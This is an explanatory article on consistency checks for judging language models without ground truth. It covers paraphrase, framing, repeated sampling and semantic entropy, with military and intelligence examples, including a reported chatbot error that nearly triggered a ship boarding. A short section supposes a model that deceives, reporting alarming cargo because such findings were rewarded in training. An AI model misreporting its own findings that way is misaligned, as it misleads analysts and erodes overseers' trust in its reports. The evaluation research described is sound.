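# Checking a language model's reliability and honesty without knowing the right answer

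## Judging an answer that nobody can yet check

A consistency check tests a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by comparing its outputs with one another instead of with the correct answer. The usual way to measure a model's reliability is to ask it questions with established answers and count how many it gets right. In intelligence analysis and military planning, the correct answer, which researchers call the ground truth, is often missing when someone has to decide, and sometimes it never becomes available. Consistency checks are meant for those cases. Typically, the tester changes a question in a way that should either leave the right answer the same or move it in a known direction, then sees whether the model's answer stays the same or moves as it should. Each changed version of the question is called a variant.

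### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, and a chatbot had supplied its central finding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

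Schuler (2026) summarizes the events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and returned the conclusion about nuclear components. Next, the analyst had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like any other finished product. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

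CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The Pentagon defended its verification of intelligence as rigorous, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). Three US senators demanded an investigation into the use of AI in military operations, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026). All these outlets drew on CNN's reporting, so the details of the episode depend on the accounts of four anonymous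 people.

The public accounts do not show whether a consistency check would have caught the mistake. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive reports whether anyone asked the chatbot again, in the same words or different ones. If the chatbot had made up the nuclear components, a second attempt might well have produced some other cargo, and the mismatch would have been a warning. If something in the manifest or the intercepts had caused the error, the chatbot would probably have given the same false answer every time. People caught the mistake by going back to the sources behind the claim, when aircraft were already in the air.

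### Why ground truth is scarce

Secrecy is the most obvious reason an answer can't be checked. A government that ships weapons components tries to keep them off the manifest, and the few people who know what was shipped are not available to grade an analyst's answers. Even when one office has the answer, another may not have access to it.

Delay is another difficulty. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that a model's forecasts can't be scored until their dates arrive, which doesn't help someone who has to act on them now. Even then, it takes many forecasts to judge how good they are. If a model gives a blockade a 30% chance and the blockade happens, the forecast may still have been a good one.

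Acting on an answer can also make it impossible to check. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a judge jails a suspect, so nobody can verify the prediction that the suspect would commit another crime. The same problem arises when a defender responds to a warning of attack by reinforcing the border. If no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the reinforcement may have prevented the attack.

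Plans are even harder to judge, because more than one plan can be good. One staff might propose evacuating an embassy by air and another by road, and both proposals might be sound. The commander carries out only one, so nobody sees how the other would have gone. A model that recommends the road on Monday and the airfield on Tuesday isn't necessarily wrong, but it has made a mistake if it gives two different lengths for the same road. So a consistency check has to test the facts and estimates inside the plan, and can't simply ask for the same plan twice.

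Eventual success doesn't show that every judgment along the way was sound. A chess program's strength is easy to measure by its wins, but nobody can tell from a win alone which of its forty moves were poor. Likewise, a successful operation may have relied on several bad estimates that happened not to matter.

### Error, overconfidence, sycophancy, deception

Press accounts of the ship used the word "hallucination", which can mean any false statement that a model produces fluently. The word is too broad for testing, because a model's answer can be faulty in at least four ways, and a check that is good at finding one kind of fault may miss another.

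Error is the simplest: the output is false. The model names centrifuge parts, and the crates hold water pumps.

A model is overconfident when it states more certainty than its accuracy warrants. Overconfidence is a property of many answers taken together. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every cargo identification but gets six in ten right is overconfident about all of them, including the correct ones.

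Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards the user's stated view without new evidence. For example, two analysts have the same ship's manifest. One tells the model that the ship is surely carrying nuclear components, the other tells it that the ship surely isn't, and the model agrees with both. One of those two answers is correct, so counting errors is a poor way to find sycophancy.

Deception means misleading someone to serve a goal, which is different from being wrong. A model would be deceiving if its own reasoning indicated water pumps but it reported centrifuge parts because alarming findings had earned it better ratings in training. A model could also deceive with true statements, by leaving out the one that matters.

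The published facts about the Chinese ship show that the chatbot's answer was wrong, but not how certain it sounded, whether the analyst's question was leading, or whether the chatbot was pursuing anything that could properly be called a goal. There is no good reason to assume that it was pursuing one.

Consistency does not reliably show whether a model is correct or honest. If the manifest lists an item under a trade name that also belongs to an enrichment component, the model may misidentify the item as that component in all twenty of twenty attempts. A false answer that the model repeats in every attempt is called a self-consistent error. An honest model can also give inconsistent answers. Asked twice for the chance that a ship will dock by Friday, it may say 45% and then 60% because the evidence is thin and a little randomness changes the figure, without hiding anything either time. Fluri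 and colleagues suggested that consistency tests might help detect lies, assuming that consistency is easier for a model that is telling the truth, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

### What a contradiction proves

If one answer from a model places a ship in port, loading, on 3 March, and another answer from the same model places it at sea without a stop from 1 to 6 March, a reader who doesn't know where the ship was can still tell that at least one answer is false. The contradiction doesn't show which one. Both may be false, since the ship could have spent the month in dry dock.

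Fluri and colleagues put this reasoning into a general form. Let x₁, x₂, … be questions, let f(x₁), f(x₂), … be the model's answers to them, and let y₁, y₂, … be the correct answers, which exist but which nobody has. A consistency rule consists of a condition P on the questions, which a human can verify, and a relation Q, which must hold among the correct answers whenever P holds among the questions. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all questions,

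P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Suppose that P holds and the model's answers break Q. The correct answers satisfy Q, so at least one of the model's answers must be wrong. We can conclude this without knowing the value of any y.

Their example is a forecast for the 2026 football World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. If it gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing Argentina's real chances. A bettor could use such a pair for arbitrage, making a profit whatever the result.

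A single failed consistency check is enough to show that something is wrong, but no number of passes shows that the answers are right, because a model can be consistently wrong. Passing doesn't even show that the model is consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues note that proving consistency over all possible inputs is hard for most properties.

The check also depends heavily on whether P really implies Q. The three researchers mostly used rules in which it always does, so that every violation is a real mistake, and accepted that they would miss mistakes that looser rules might have caught. With questions in ordinary English, the implication is seldom so certain. When a model gives different answers to two wordings of an intelligence question, someone has to check whether the wordings really mean the same thing.

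### From software testing to chess

Software engineers used this idea before language models existed, and they call it metamorphic testing. When they can't say what a program's output should be, they test whether a known relation holds between several outputs. For example, a programmer may be unable to confirm that a route planner has found the shortest way from one town to another. But if every road is two-way, the shortest way back must have the same length, so a planner that returns 212 km out and 230 km back has a bug. Fluri and colleagues applied the method to problems whose correct answers are beyond human knowledge, rather than just hard to obtain.

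Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that plays far above human level. It rates any position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win), and no human can judge whether that number is right. But when a position has no pawns and no castling, the rules are the same in every direction, so a correct rating must stay the same when the board is rotated or mirrored. Researchers generated 200,000 such positions, applied rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in Leela's rating. The difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions, and it exceeded 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, in 0.09% of them (about 180).

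In a related test, the researchers played the move Leela recommended and checked its evaluation again, which should hardly have changed. In one position from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to zero. The contradiction showed that at least one estimate was wrong, and someone who knew chess could tell it was the first, because the recommended move gave White an opening for checkmate.

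Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random positions with ones that an algorithm had evolved to maximise the inconsistency. A low failure rate on randomly chosen questions is therefore a weak assurance if an adversary chooses the question, or if it simply comes from an unusual situation.

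The same paper reports that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse in later years, and that GPT-3.5-turbo granted bail to a defendant only after the testers added a crime to the defendant's record. Both models are long out of date, and only rerunning the test would show whether a model from late 2026 has the same failings.

### Runs and temperature

In the chess experiment, the researchers ran Leela in a deterministic mode, in which the same position always gets the same number, so any difference had to come from turning the board. Tests of language models usually lack this convenience, because a model normally gives each candidate for the next word a probability and then picks one of them partly at random. One sampled answer to one prompt is called a run, and two runs of the same prompt can differ.

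Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a model is writing a sentence about the cargo, it might give "centrifuge" a probability of 60% and "pump" 40% at the decisive point, at a temperature of 1. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5 the split becomes about 69 to 31, and at 2 about 55 to 45. At zero, by convention, the model always picks the more likely word.

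A difference between the answers to two variants may be due to chance, and the only way to find out is to run each variant several times. At a temperature of zero, ten identical answers are hardly ten pieces of evidence, because a model that favours an answer by only 60 to 40 will still give it every time. Measures of spread also need some randomness. One example is semantic entropy, which tracks how widely repeated answers scatter over different meanings. Fluri and colleagues observe that averaging over several runs makes a model more consistent, but they add that a model which often contradicts itself through randomness alone should not be used for high-stakes decisions.

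### Calibration and AUROC

Research on these checks often uses two measures. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its statements prove true. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements to which it gives an 80% probability are true. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates bad outputs from good ones. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

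Suppose a model makes four statements about a ship whose history is fully known.

| Statement | Stated probability | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| It called at Karachi in May | 95% | true |
| It changed its flag last year | 90% | false |
| It has had one owner since launch | 85% | true |
| It left port heavier than it arrived | 80% | false |

The stated probabilities average 87.5%, and half of the statements are true. On this tiny sample the model is badly overconfident.

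To compute AUROC, we treat a low stated probability as the sign of a bad answer. Pairing each of the two false statements with each of the two true ones gives four pairs. The false statement at 80% is below both true ones, so those two pairs are ranked correctly. The false statement at 90% is below the true one at 95%, which is correct, but above the true one at 85%, which is wrong. Three of the four pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 0.75.

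A model can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Subtracting 37.5 points from every probability in the table makes the average match the share of true statements but leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order does not change. A model that gives 50% for every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

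Both calculations need the last column of the table. A consistency check needs no answer key, but measuring how often it catches a false answer requires a known-answer set, a small set of comparable questions with established answers. For intelligence work, the obvious source is old cases that have since come to light. However, the model may have read about these cases in training, and if so, its results on them will overstate how well it does on the question at hand.

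## Rewording the question and changing its framing

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question in several wordings and see whether its answer changes. Suppose an analyst gives a model a ship's manifest and a list of its port calls, and asks it to rate the risk that the ship is carrying enrichment equipment as low, medium or high. The analyst can't inspect the cargo, but rewording the question doesn't change what the ship is carrying, so the rating should be the same for every wording.

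### Writing the variants

Before writing any variants, the tester lists what must stay fixed: the evidence, what the model has to judge, the possible answers and what each answer means. For example, "high" might be defined as a probability above 60%. Without a definition, the model could use a different cutoff for each wording, and the test would partly measure changes in how it interprets "high".

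Rewording a question can accidentally change its meaning. "How great is the risk?" differs from "How likely is it?" because a risk can be great when the consequences would be terrible, even if the event is unlikely. Replacing "Is it risky to let the ship pass?" with "Is it safe to let the ship pass?" reverses the meaning of yes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report making this second mistake in the first version of *JudgeSense*, their benchmark for models that grade other models' work. One wording reversed yes and no, which made every model look less consistent than it was. They withdrew that version and built a new one with automatic checks that both wordings ask for the same set of answers in the same direction. They acknowledge that such checks can't show that two instructions ask for the same judgement.

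At least two people who haven't seen the model's answers should compare each pair of wordings and try to think of evidence that would make the right answer to one differ from the right answer to the other. If any of them succeeds, the tester drops the variant. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) followed a similar rule, dropping a paraphrase if either of two judges rejected it. It also selected paraphrases without using the tested models' answers. This matters because a tester who keeps only the wordings that change the model's answer will always find a flaw.

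Each variant then needs several runs, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Alternating between the wordings is sensible because a provider may update a hosted model partway through the test.

Finally, the tester extracts the decision from each answer and ignores the prose around it, because rigid scoring can miss correct answers phrased in unexpected words. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested 12 prompt templates on seven models and found that such scoring caused much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. The variation shrank substantially when another model judged what the answers meant.

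### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

| Change | Example | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Rate the risk that this ship is carrying enrichment equipment" becomes "What is your rating of the risk that enrichment equipment is aboard this ship?" | None |
| Order or format | The port calls come before the manifest, or "high" comes first in the list of answers | None |
| Gain or loss framing | "Seven of the last ten searches found nothing" becomes "Three of the last ten searches found something" | None |
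| Names or role | Colours replace the countries' names, or the model advises a navy instead of a customs office | None, unless the name or role carries relevant information |
| Facts | The ship made another port call | The rating may change |

Order and format can matter more than paraphrase. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. Word-level damage such as typos and stray spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points on average, while the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost up to 9.3 points from word-level damage and 5.7 from paraphrase. Newer models have replaced both, but scanned manifests still contain typos, so a tester should include the document as it will really arrive. Romanou and colleagues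 also suspect that paraphrases written by a model may make a question easier by tidying its language, so it's worth having people write some of them.

Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers without changing its average accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing made no detectable difference to their accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of their answers, with the gains and losses roughly cancelling out. That cancellation doesn't help someone who needs a correct answer to a single question.

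Framing presents the same facts in a different light. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently between logically equivalent options depending on how someone describes them. A leading question can have a similar effect on a model. In *FramingQA* (2026), each question names either the correct answer or a wrong one, as in "Does the manifest show centrifuge parts?" and "Does the manifest show water pumps?" The evidence stays fixed, but models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact in law, medicine, finance and robotics. (Adding the user's own opinion is a separate test, for sycophancy.)

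Models can often guess which countries are involved even when their names are hidden. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had models judge whether answers about international conflicts favoured one side. With only the countries' names replaced, one judge, GLM-4.7, could still identify both countries in 45% of the pairs in active conflict. More thorough masking cut this to 10%. Hiding the identities lowered the share of comparisons that came out in Israel's favour from 78% to 50%, but Ukraine's share only fell from 82% to 72%. A change like this isn't necessarily evidence of prejudice, because in a crisis question, masking a country's name also removes information about its arsenal and doctrine.

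### Telling a wording effect from chance

Suppose the model rates the ship "high risk" in 14 of 20 runs under one wording and in 6 of 20 under another. The proportions are 0.70 and 0.30, a gap of 0.40. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the whole test, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) ≈ 0.14

The gap is nearly three times its standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.68, so the wording probably matters, though it's hard to say how much. For counts this small, Fisher's exact test is safer than the standard error. It gives a p-value of 0.026, meaning that if the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2.6% of the time.

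Twenty runs per wording can detect only big effects. The tester would need about 390 runs per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 between proportions near one half. Finding no significant difference after 20 runs is therefore weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter. To show that an effect is negligible, the tester has to choose a margin in advance and test whether the difference lies inside it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did this with 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. It gave models no special instructions, an expert persona or a strict answer format, and showed that the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two percentage points across these prompts. Small models showed no significant differences either, but their scores varied too much to establish equivalence.

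Trying many variants raises the risk of a false alarm. Five wordings make ten possible pairs, and ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.5% here. The split of 14 to 6 no longer passes, but 15 to 5 would, with a p-value of about 0.004. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Both methods must count every comparison the tester tried, including those with unremarkable results.

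Studies with many questions can compare the effect of rewording a question with that of repeating it unchanged. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when researchers repeated an identical request and 0.52 when they paraphrased the instruction. Chance could not explain most of the variation across paraphrases.

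Bellibatlu and colleagues built this comparison into their measure. They had 25 models each judge 880 items under two wordings, and also repeated identical prompts. From the rate at which a model's judgments agreed across wordings, they subtracted the rate at which they agreed across identical prompts. Two models' ratings of the coherence of summaries, on a scale from 1 to 5, show why this is necessary. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating after rewording 67% of the time, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 63% of the time. Llama always repeated its rating when the prompt was unchanged, so its disagreements came from the wording. DeepSeek repeated its rating only 63% of the time on an unchanged prompt, so its disagreements after rewording were no more frequent than its random variation.

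The DeepSeek result doesn't show that wording is harmless, because when a model's self-agreement is already that low, rewording can't reduce agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret cases where self-agreement is below 90%. Among the remaining cases, rewording reduced agreement by about 18 percentage points on the five-point ratings and by between 3 and 6 points on tasks with two possible answers. The drop was still largest for the ratings when the researchers collapsed the scale to two levels. If a tester can ask a yes-or-no question about the ship, it is probably a better choice than a scale.

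Even when rewording a question changes the answers more than random variation would, that doesn't show which feature of the wording caused the change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. A harmless paraphrase changed 14.1%, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. In a separate experiment on medical triage, 14 of the 24 effects they tested exceeded random variation, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the words.

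A test of framing needs three versions of the question: the original, the new frame, and a neutral paraphrase that changes about as many words. If the new frame changes the answer no more than the paraphrase does, the test has shown only that the model is sensitive to wording in general. This comparison can also hide a real framing effect. Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the baseline too high.

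Rewording doesn't always matter. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* tested 262 paraphrased prompts four times each on four models and found no reliable shift in its main measures. The paper limits this finding to the rewrites it tested.

### The Taiwan Strait wargame

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) describes an early military test. Earlier wargame studies had models choose from a list of actions, but this one had them write their advice freely. In the scenario, American and Chinese forces confront each other in the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats crowd a US destroyer that has a mechanical fault and fire on a helicopter coming to help it, and the American commander decides not to shoot back. The model has to recommend a course of action to the US president in one short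 paragraph.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now long out of date. They ran 20 simulations per model. In each simulation, the model answered the same prompt 20 times at temperature 1.0.

The researchers compared the paragraphs using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. A small language model converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and combines the similarities into one score, here rescaled to run from roughly 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The researchers defined inconsistency as one minus this score and averaged it over all 190 pairs of the 20 responses.

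To interpret the inconsistency scores, they also had GPT-4o mini alter answers to general-knowledge questions, then scored each altered text against the original. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, reordering clauses or sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the structure gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning, which is a reasonable but not a sharp cut-off.

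All five models' advice varied more than synonyms and word order could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. In the second stage of the scenario, the American destroyer opened fire and killed Chinese fishermen, and China either called for calm or claimed control of the waters and airspace around Taiwan. The advice became more consistent in both versions, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer sensible responses.

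Lowering the temperature made the OpenAI models more consistent, but even at 0.2 their advice varied more than texts with the same meaning should.

Replacing the countries' names with colours made no significant difference to the inconsistency of most models. The names may still have influenced the advice. If a model recommended a blockade in every run with the real names and negotiations in every run with the colours, its inconsistency would be zero in both cases.

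The last experiments changed the prompt and set the temperature to zero, so that any differences would come from the prompt. For the milder changes (Level One), the researchers wrote two equivalent alternatives to each bullet point and made 20 prompts by choosing among the versions at random. The advice still varied in meaning, but significantly less than it had by chance with a fixed prompt at the default temperature of 1.0. For most of the models they could compare, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2, and for GPT-4 it caused less.

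For Level Two, the researchers combined five crises, two countries to advise and two roles, in which the model was either an adviser or an automated decision-maker whose orders would take effect without question. Inconsistency rose to roughly the level produced by a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models, and of 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers assumed that all these prompts called for the same decision, although they acknowledged that a model's background knowledge might affect its answers. That assumption is hard to accept, because a clash over Taiwan is different from a border dispute between India and Pakistan, and the best advice may differ for the United States and China. Only the Level One result therefore isolates the effect of rewording.

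### Framing in later crisis studies

Later studies returned to fixed options, which show whether the decision itself changes. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether models take more risks when a crisis threatens a loss than when it offers a gain, as people tend to. The options all had the same expected value. For example, a model might choose among a certain gain of half a point, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two.

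In a maritime crisis scenario, five models chose to negotiate in 55% of their combined runs when the description stressed gains and in 24% when it stressed losses. In nearly all the other runs, they chose to match the opponent's move. A border dispute gave similar results (68% and 25%), but a trade-route crisis did not (82% and 88%). When Payne reduced the scenarios to mathematical symbols, the pattern disappeared.

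Payne reports 20 p-values for these crises, one for each model in each of four scenarios, including a French version of the border dispute. Ten are below 0.05. After Holm's correction, only three remain significant, all from Claude Sonnet 4 in the border dispute, with or without extended reasoning. The pooled gaps in the maritime and border crises are still far too large to be explained by chance, but most claims about a particular model in a particular crisis are weak.

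Payne's frames also sometimes change the facts. In a sports scenario that used the same method, the score is tied in the gain version, but in the loss version the coach's team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, which gives the coach a good reason to gamble.

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by asking for advice in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. Each prompt was run five times, with the options shuffled each time. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because states have different nuclear postures and some of the difference may be appropriate.

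They also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, with no significant effect on the other five models. But a threat to a state's survival is a new fact that may justify a different answer. They also didn't test a version with irrelevant extra sentences, so some of the increase may have come from adding text of any kind.

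The language of the prompt can matter more than any of these sentences. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a fictional game in which the model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, and a strike guarantees victory. When that country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language, four of them almost every time, which left little room for an effect to appear.

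A translation may change the meaning, so Touchent also kept the English prompt and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. But before Touchent added the language instruction, the launch rate in English was only 40%. Telling the model to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, changed its decisions almost as much as switching to Japanese did. Without the runs that had no language instruction, a tester could easily have attributed the whole difference between 93% and 37% to the language.

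### When several plans are good

The main objection to using this check on plans is that different answers may all be sound. Two examples from Shrivastava and colleagues show that this is a serious problem for a measure of textual similarity. In the first, GPT-4 recommended talks through the United Nations and withdrawing the damaged destroyer for repairs, then recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline to the other side and more automated defences for the fleet. A president could do all of this at once, yet the pair scored 0.73. In the second, GPT-4o mini recommended sending more ships to create "overwhelming force", then recommended moving the task force further away. These plans conflict, but the pair scored almost the same, at 0.72.

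Grouping the plans by meaning didn't solve the problem, because almost every plan contained some unique detail and ended up in a group of its own.

The remedy is to score specific choices. Before the test, the tester lists the decisions that matter, such as whether the task force moves closer, holds its position or pulls back, and whether its crews may return fire. Two people then read each plan without knowing which wording produced it and record the decision on each point. If 12 of 20 plans under one wording move the ships closer and 11 of 20 do so under the other, there is no sign that the wording affected that choice, however different the paragraphs look. If the numbers are 16 and 4, the wording has changed the decision.

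Giving the model a fixed menu saves the work of coding free-text answers, but the menu may leave out the answer the model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts. Models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of answers in the other areas, usually to combine options or attach conditions. In 70% of these cases, at least one of two human coders matched the model's own proposal to the option it had chosen most often from the original menu. The menu captured most decisions fairly well, but letting the model write freely and coding the result is safer when there is time.

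Even a specific choice can reasonably vary between runs, because holding position and pulling back may be about equally wise. The tester can ask the model to compare the two by a stated standard, such as the chance of avoiding further casualties. If it consistently rates them nearly equal, switching between them is not a contradiction. But if it rates holding as clearly safer in one run and pulling back as clearly safer in another, at least one of those judgements is wrong.

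A change in a model's answer can matter even when nobody knows which answer is right. In the escalation scenarios, all five runs of a prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Shuffling the options may have contributed a little, though models chose no position in the list much more often than chance would predict. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which it also recommended a non-nuclear option in another run, which an officer who asked only once would not have seen.

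## Asking the same question many times

Repeating a question in exactly the same words shows how much a model's answer depends on chance. Suppose an analyst asks a model to identify item 14 on a ship's manifest, and it says centrifuge parts in one run, a water pump in the next and an air compressor in the third. The manifest hasn't changed, so at least two of the answers are wrong, and the model chose among them more or less at random.

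A confabulation is a false answer that is also arbitrary, so it changes from run to run. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a closely related wrong one.

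Each run has to start from the original evidence. In the case of the Chinese ship, if the AI had repeated only the last step, writing the standard report, every report would probably have mentioned the nuclear components, because they were already in the text it was formatting.

### From ten answers to one number

The number of different texts a model produces is a poor measure of its uncertainty, because "a centrifuge part" and "a component for a centrifuge" are different texts with the same meaning. Semantic entropy treats them as the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it in three steps.

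The tester first collects several answers to the same prompt, each in a new conversation. Farquhar and colleagues collected ten at a temperature of 1. They also took one answer at a temperature of 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and used the variation among the ten to judge whether it was likely to be wrong.

Next, the tester groups the answers by meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". "A centrifuge rotor" entails "a centrifuge part", but not the reverse, so a strict grouping keeps them apart. A second language model usually makes these judgements, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing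 group.

The last step turns the sizes of the groups into a number. If p is the share of the answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives a result in units called nats. Suppose seven of the ten answers identify item 14 as a centrifuge part, two as a water pump and one as an air compressor. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

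Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, which is lower than the 0.80 for the 7–2–1 split above, even though seven of the ten answers agree in that split and only five do in the even one. Entropy depends on the number of meanings as well as on how dominant the most common one is, so it's worth reporting the split too.

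This version, which only counts answers, is called discrete semantic entropy. If the provider reveals each answer's probability, the tester can add up the probabilities within each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

Grouping takes some judgement. In one example from OATML, an Oxford research group, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. The group's blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes the opposite mistake. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames. Before collecting answers, an analyst should therefore decide which differences matter. For a boarding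 decision, "rotor" and "centrifuge part" can probably share a group, but "centrifuge part" and "industrial machinery" can't.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with known answers: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary mathematics). They put 400 test questions from each set to six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which made 30 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4 compared each model's best attempt with the reference answer.

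Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording rather than the meaning scored 0.691. A method that had the model judge whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687. The classifier did even worse on kinds of questions it hadn't seen in training. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is a considerable advantage when the right answers are unknown.

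These models are long out of date, and the experiments tested their recall of facts from memory. The researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. In intelligence work, by contrast, an analyst with a manifest gives the model the document. The errors that remain may come from misreading it, and the model could well misread it the same way every time.

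Farquhar and colleagues say the method is meant to detect only arbitrary errors. It does not help when a model has learned a falsehood from its training data, makes systematic reasoning errors, or systematically misleads the user. They calculated AUROC over every kind of wrong answer, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations.

### Splitting a report into single claims

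A finished intelligence report contains dozens of claims, and two versions of it will rarely agree on all of them. Comparing the full texts doesn't work well, because differences in order and emphasis can be mistaken for uncertainty about the facts. For example, one version of a report on a ship may begin with its owner and the other with its route.

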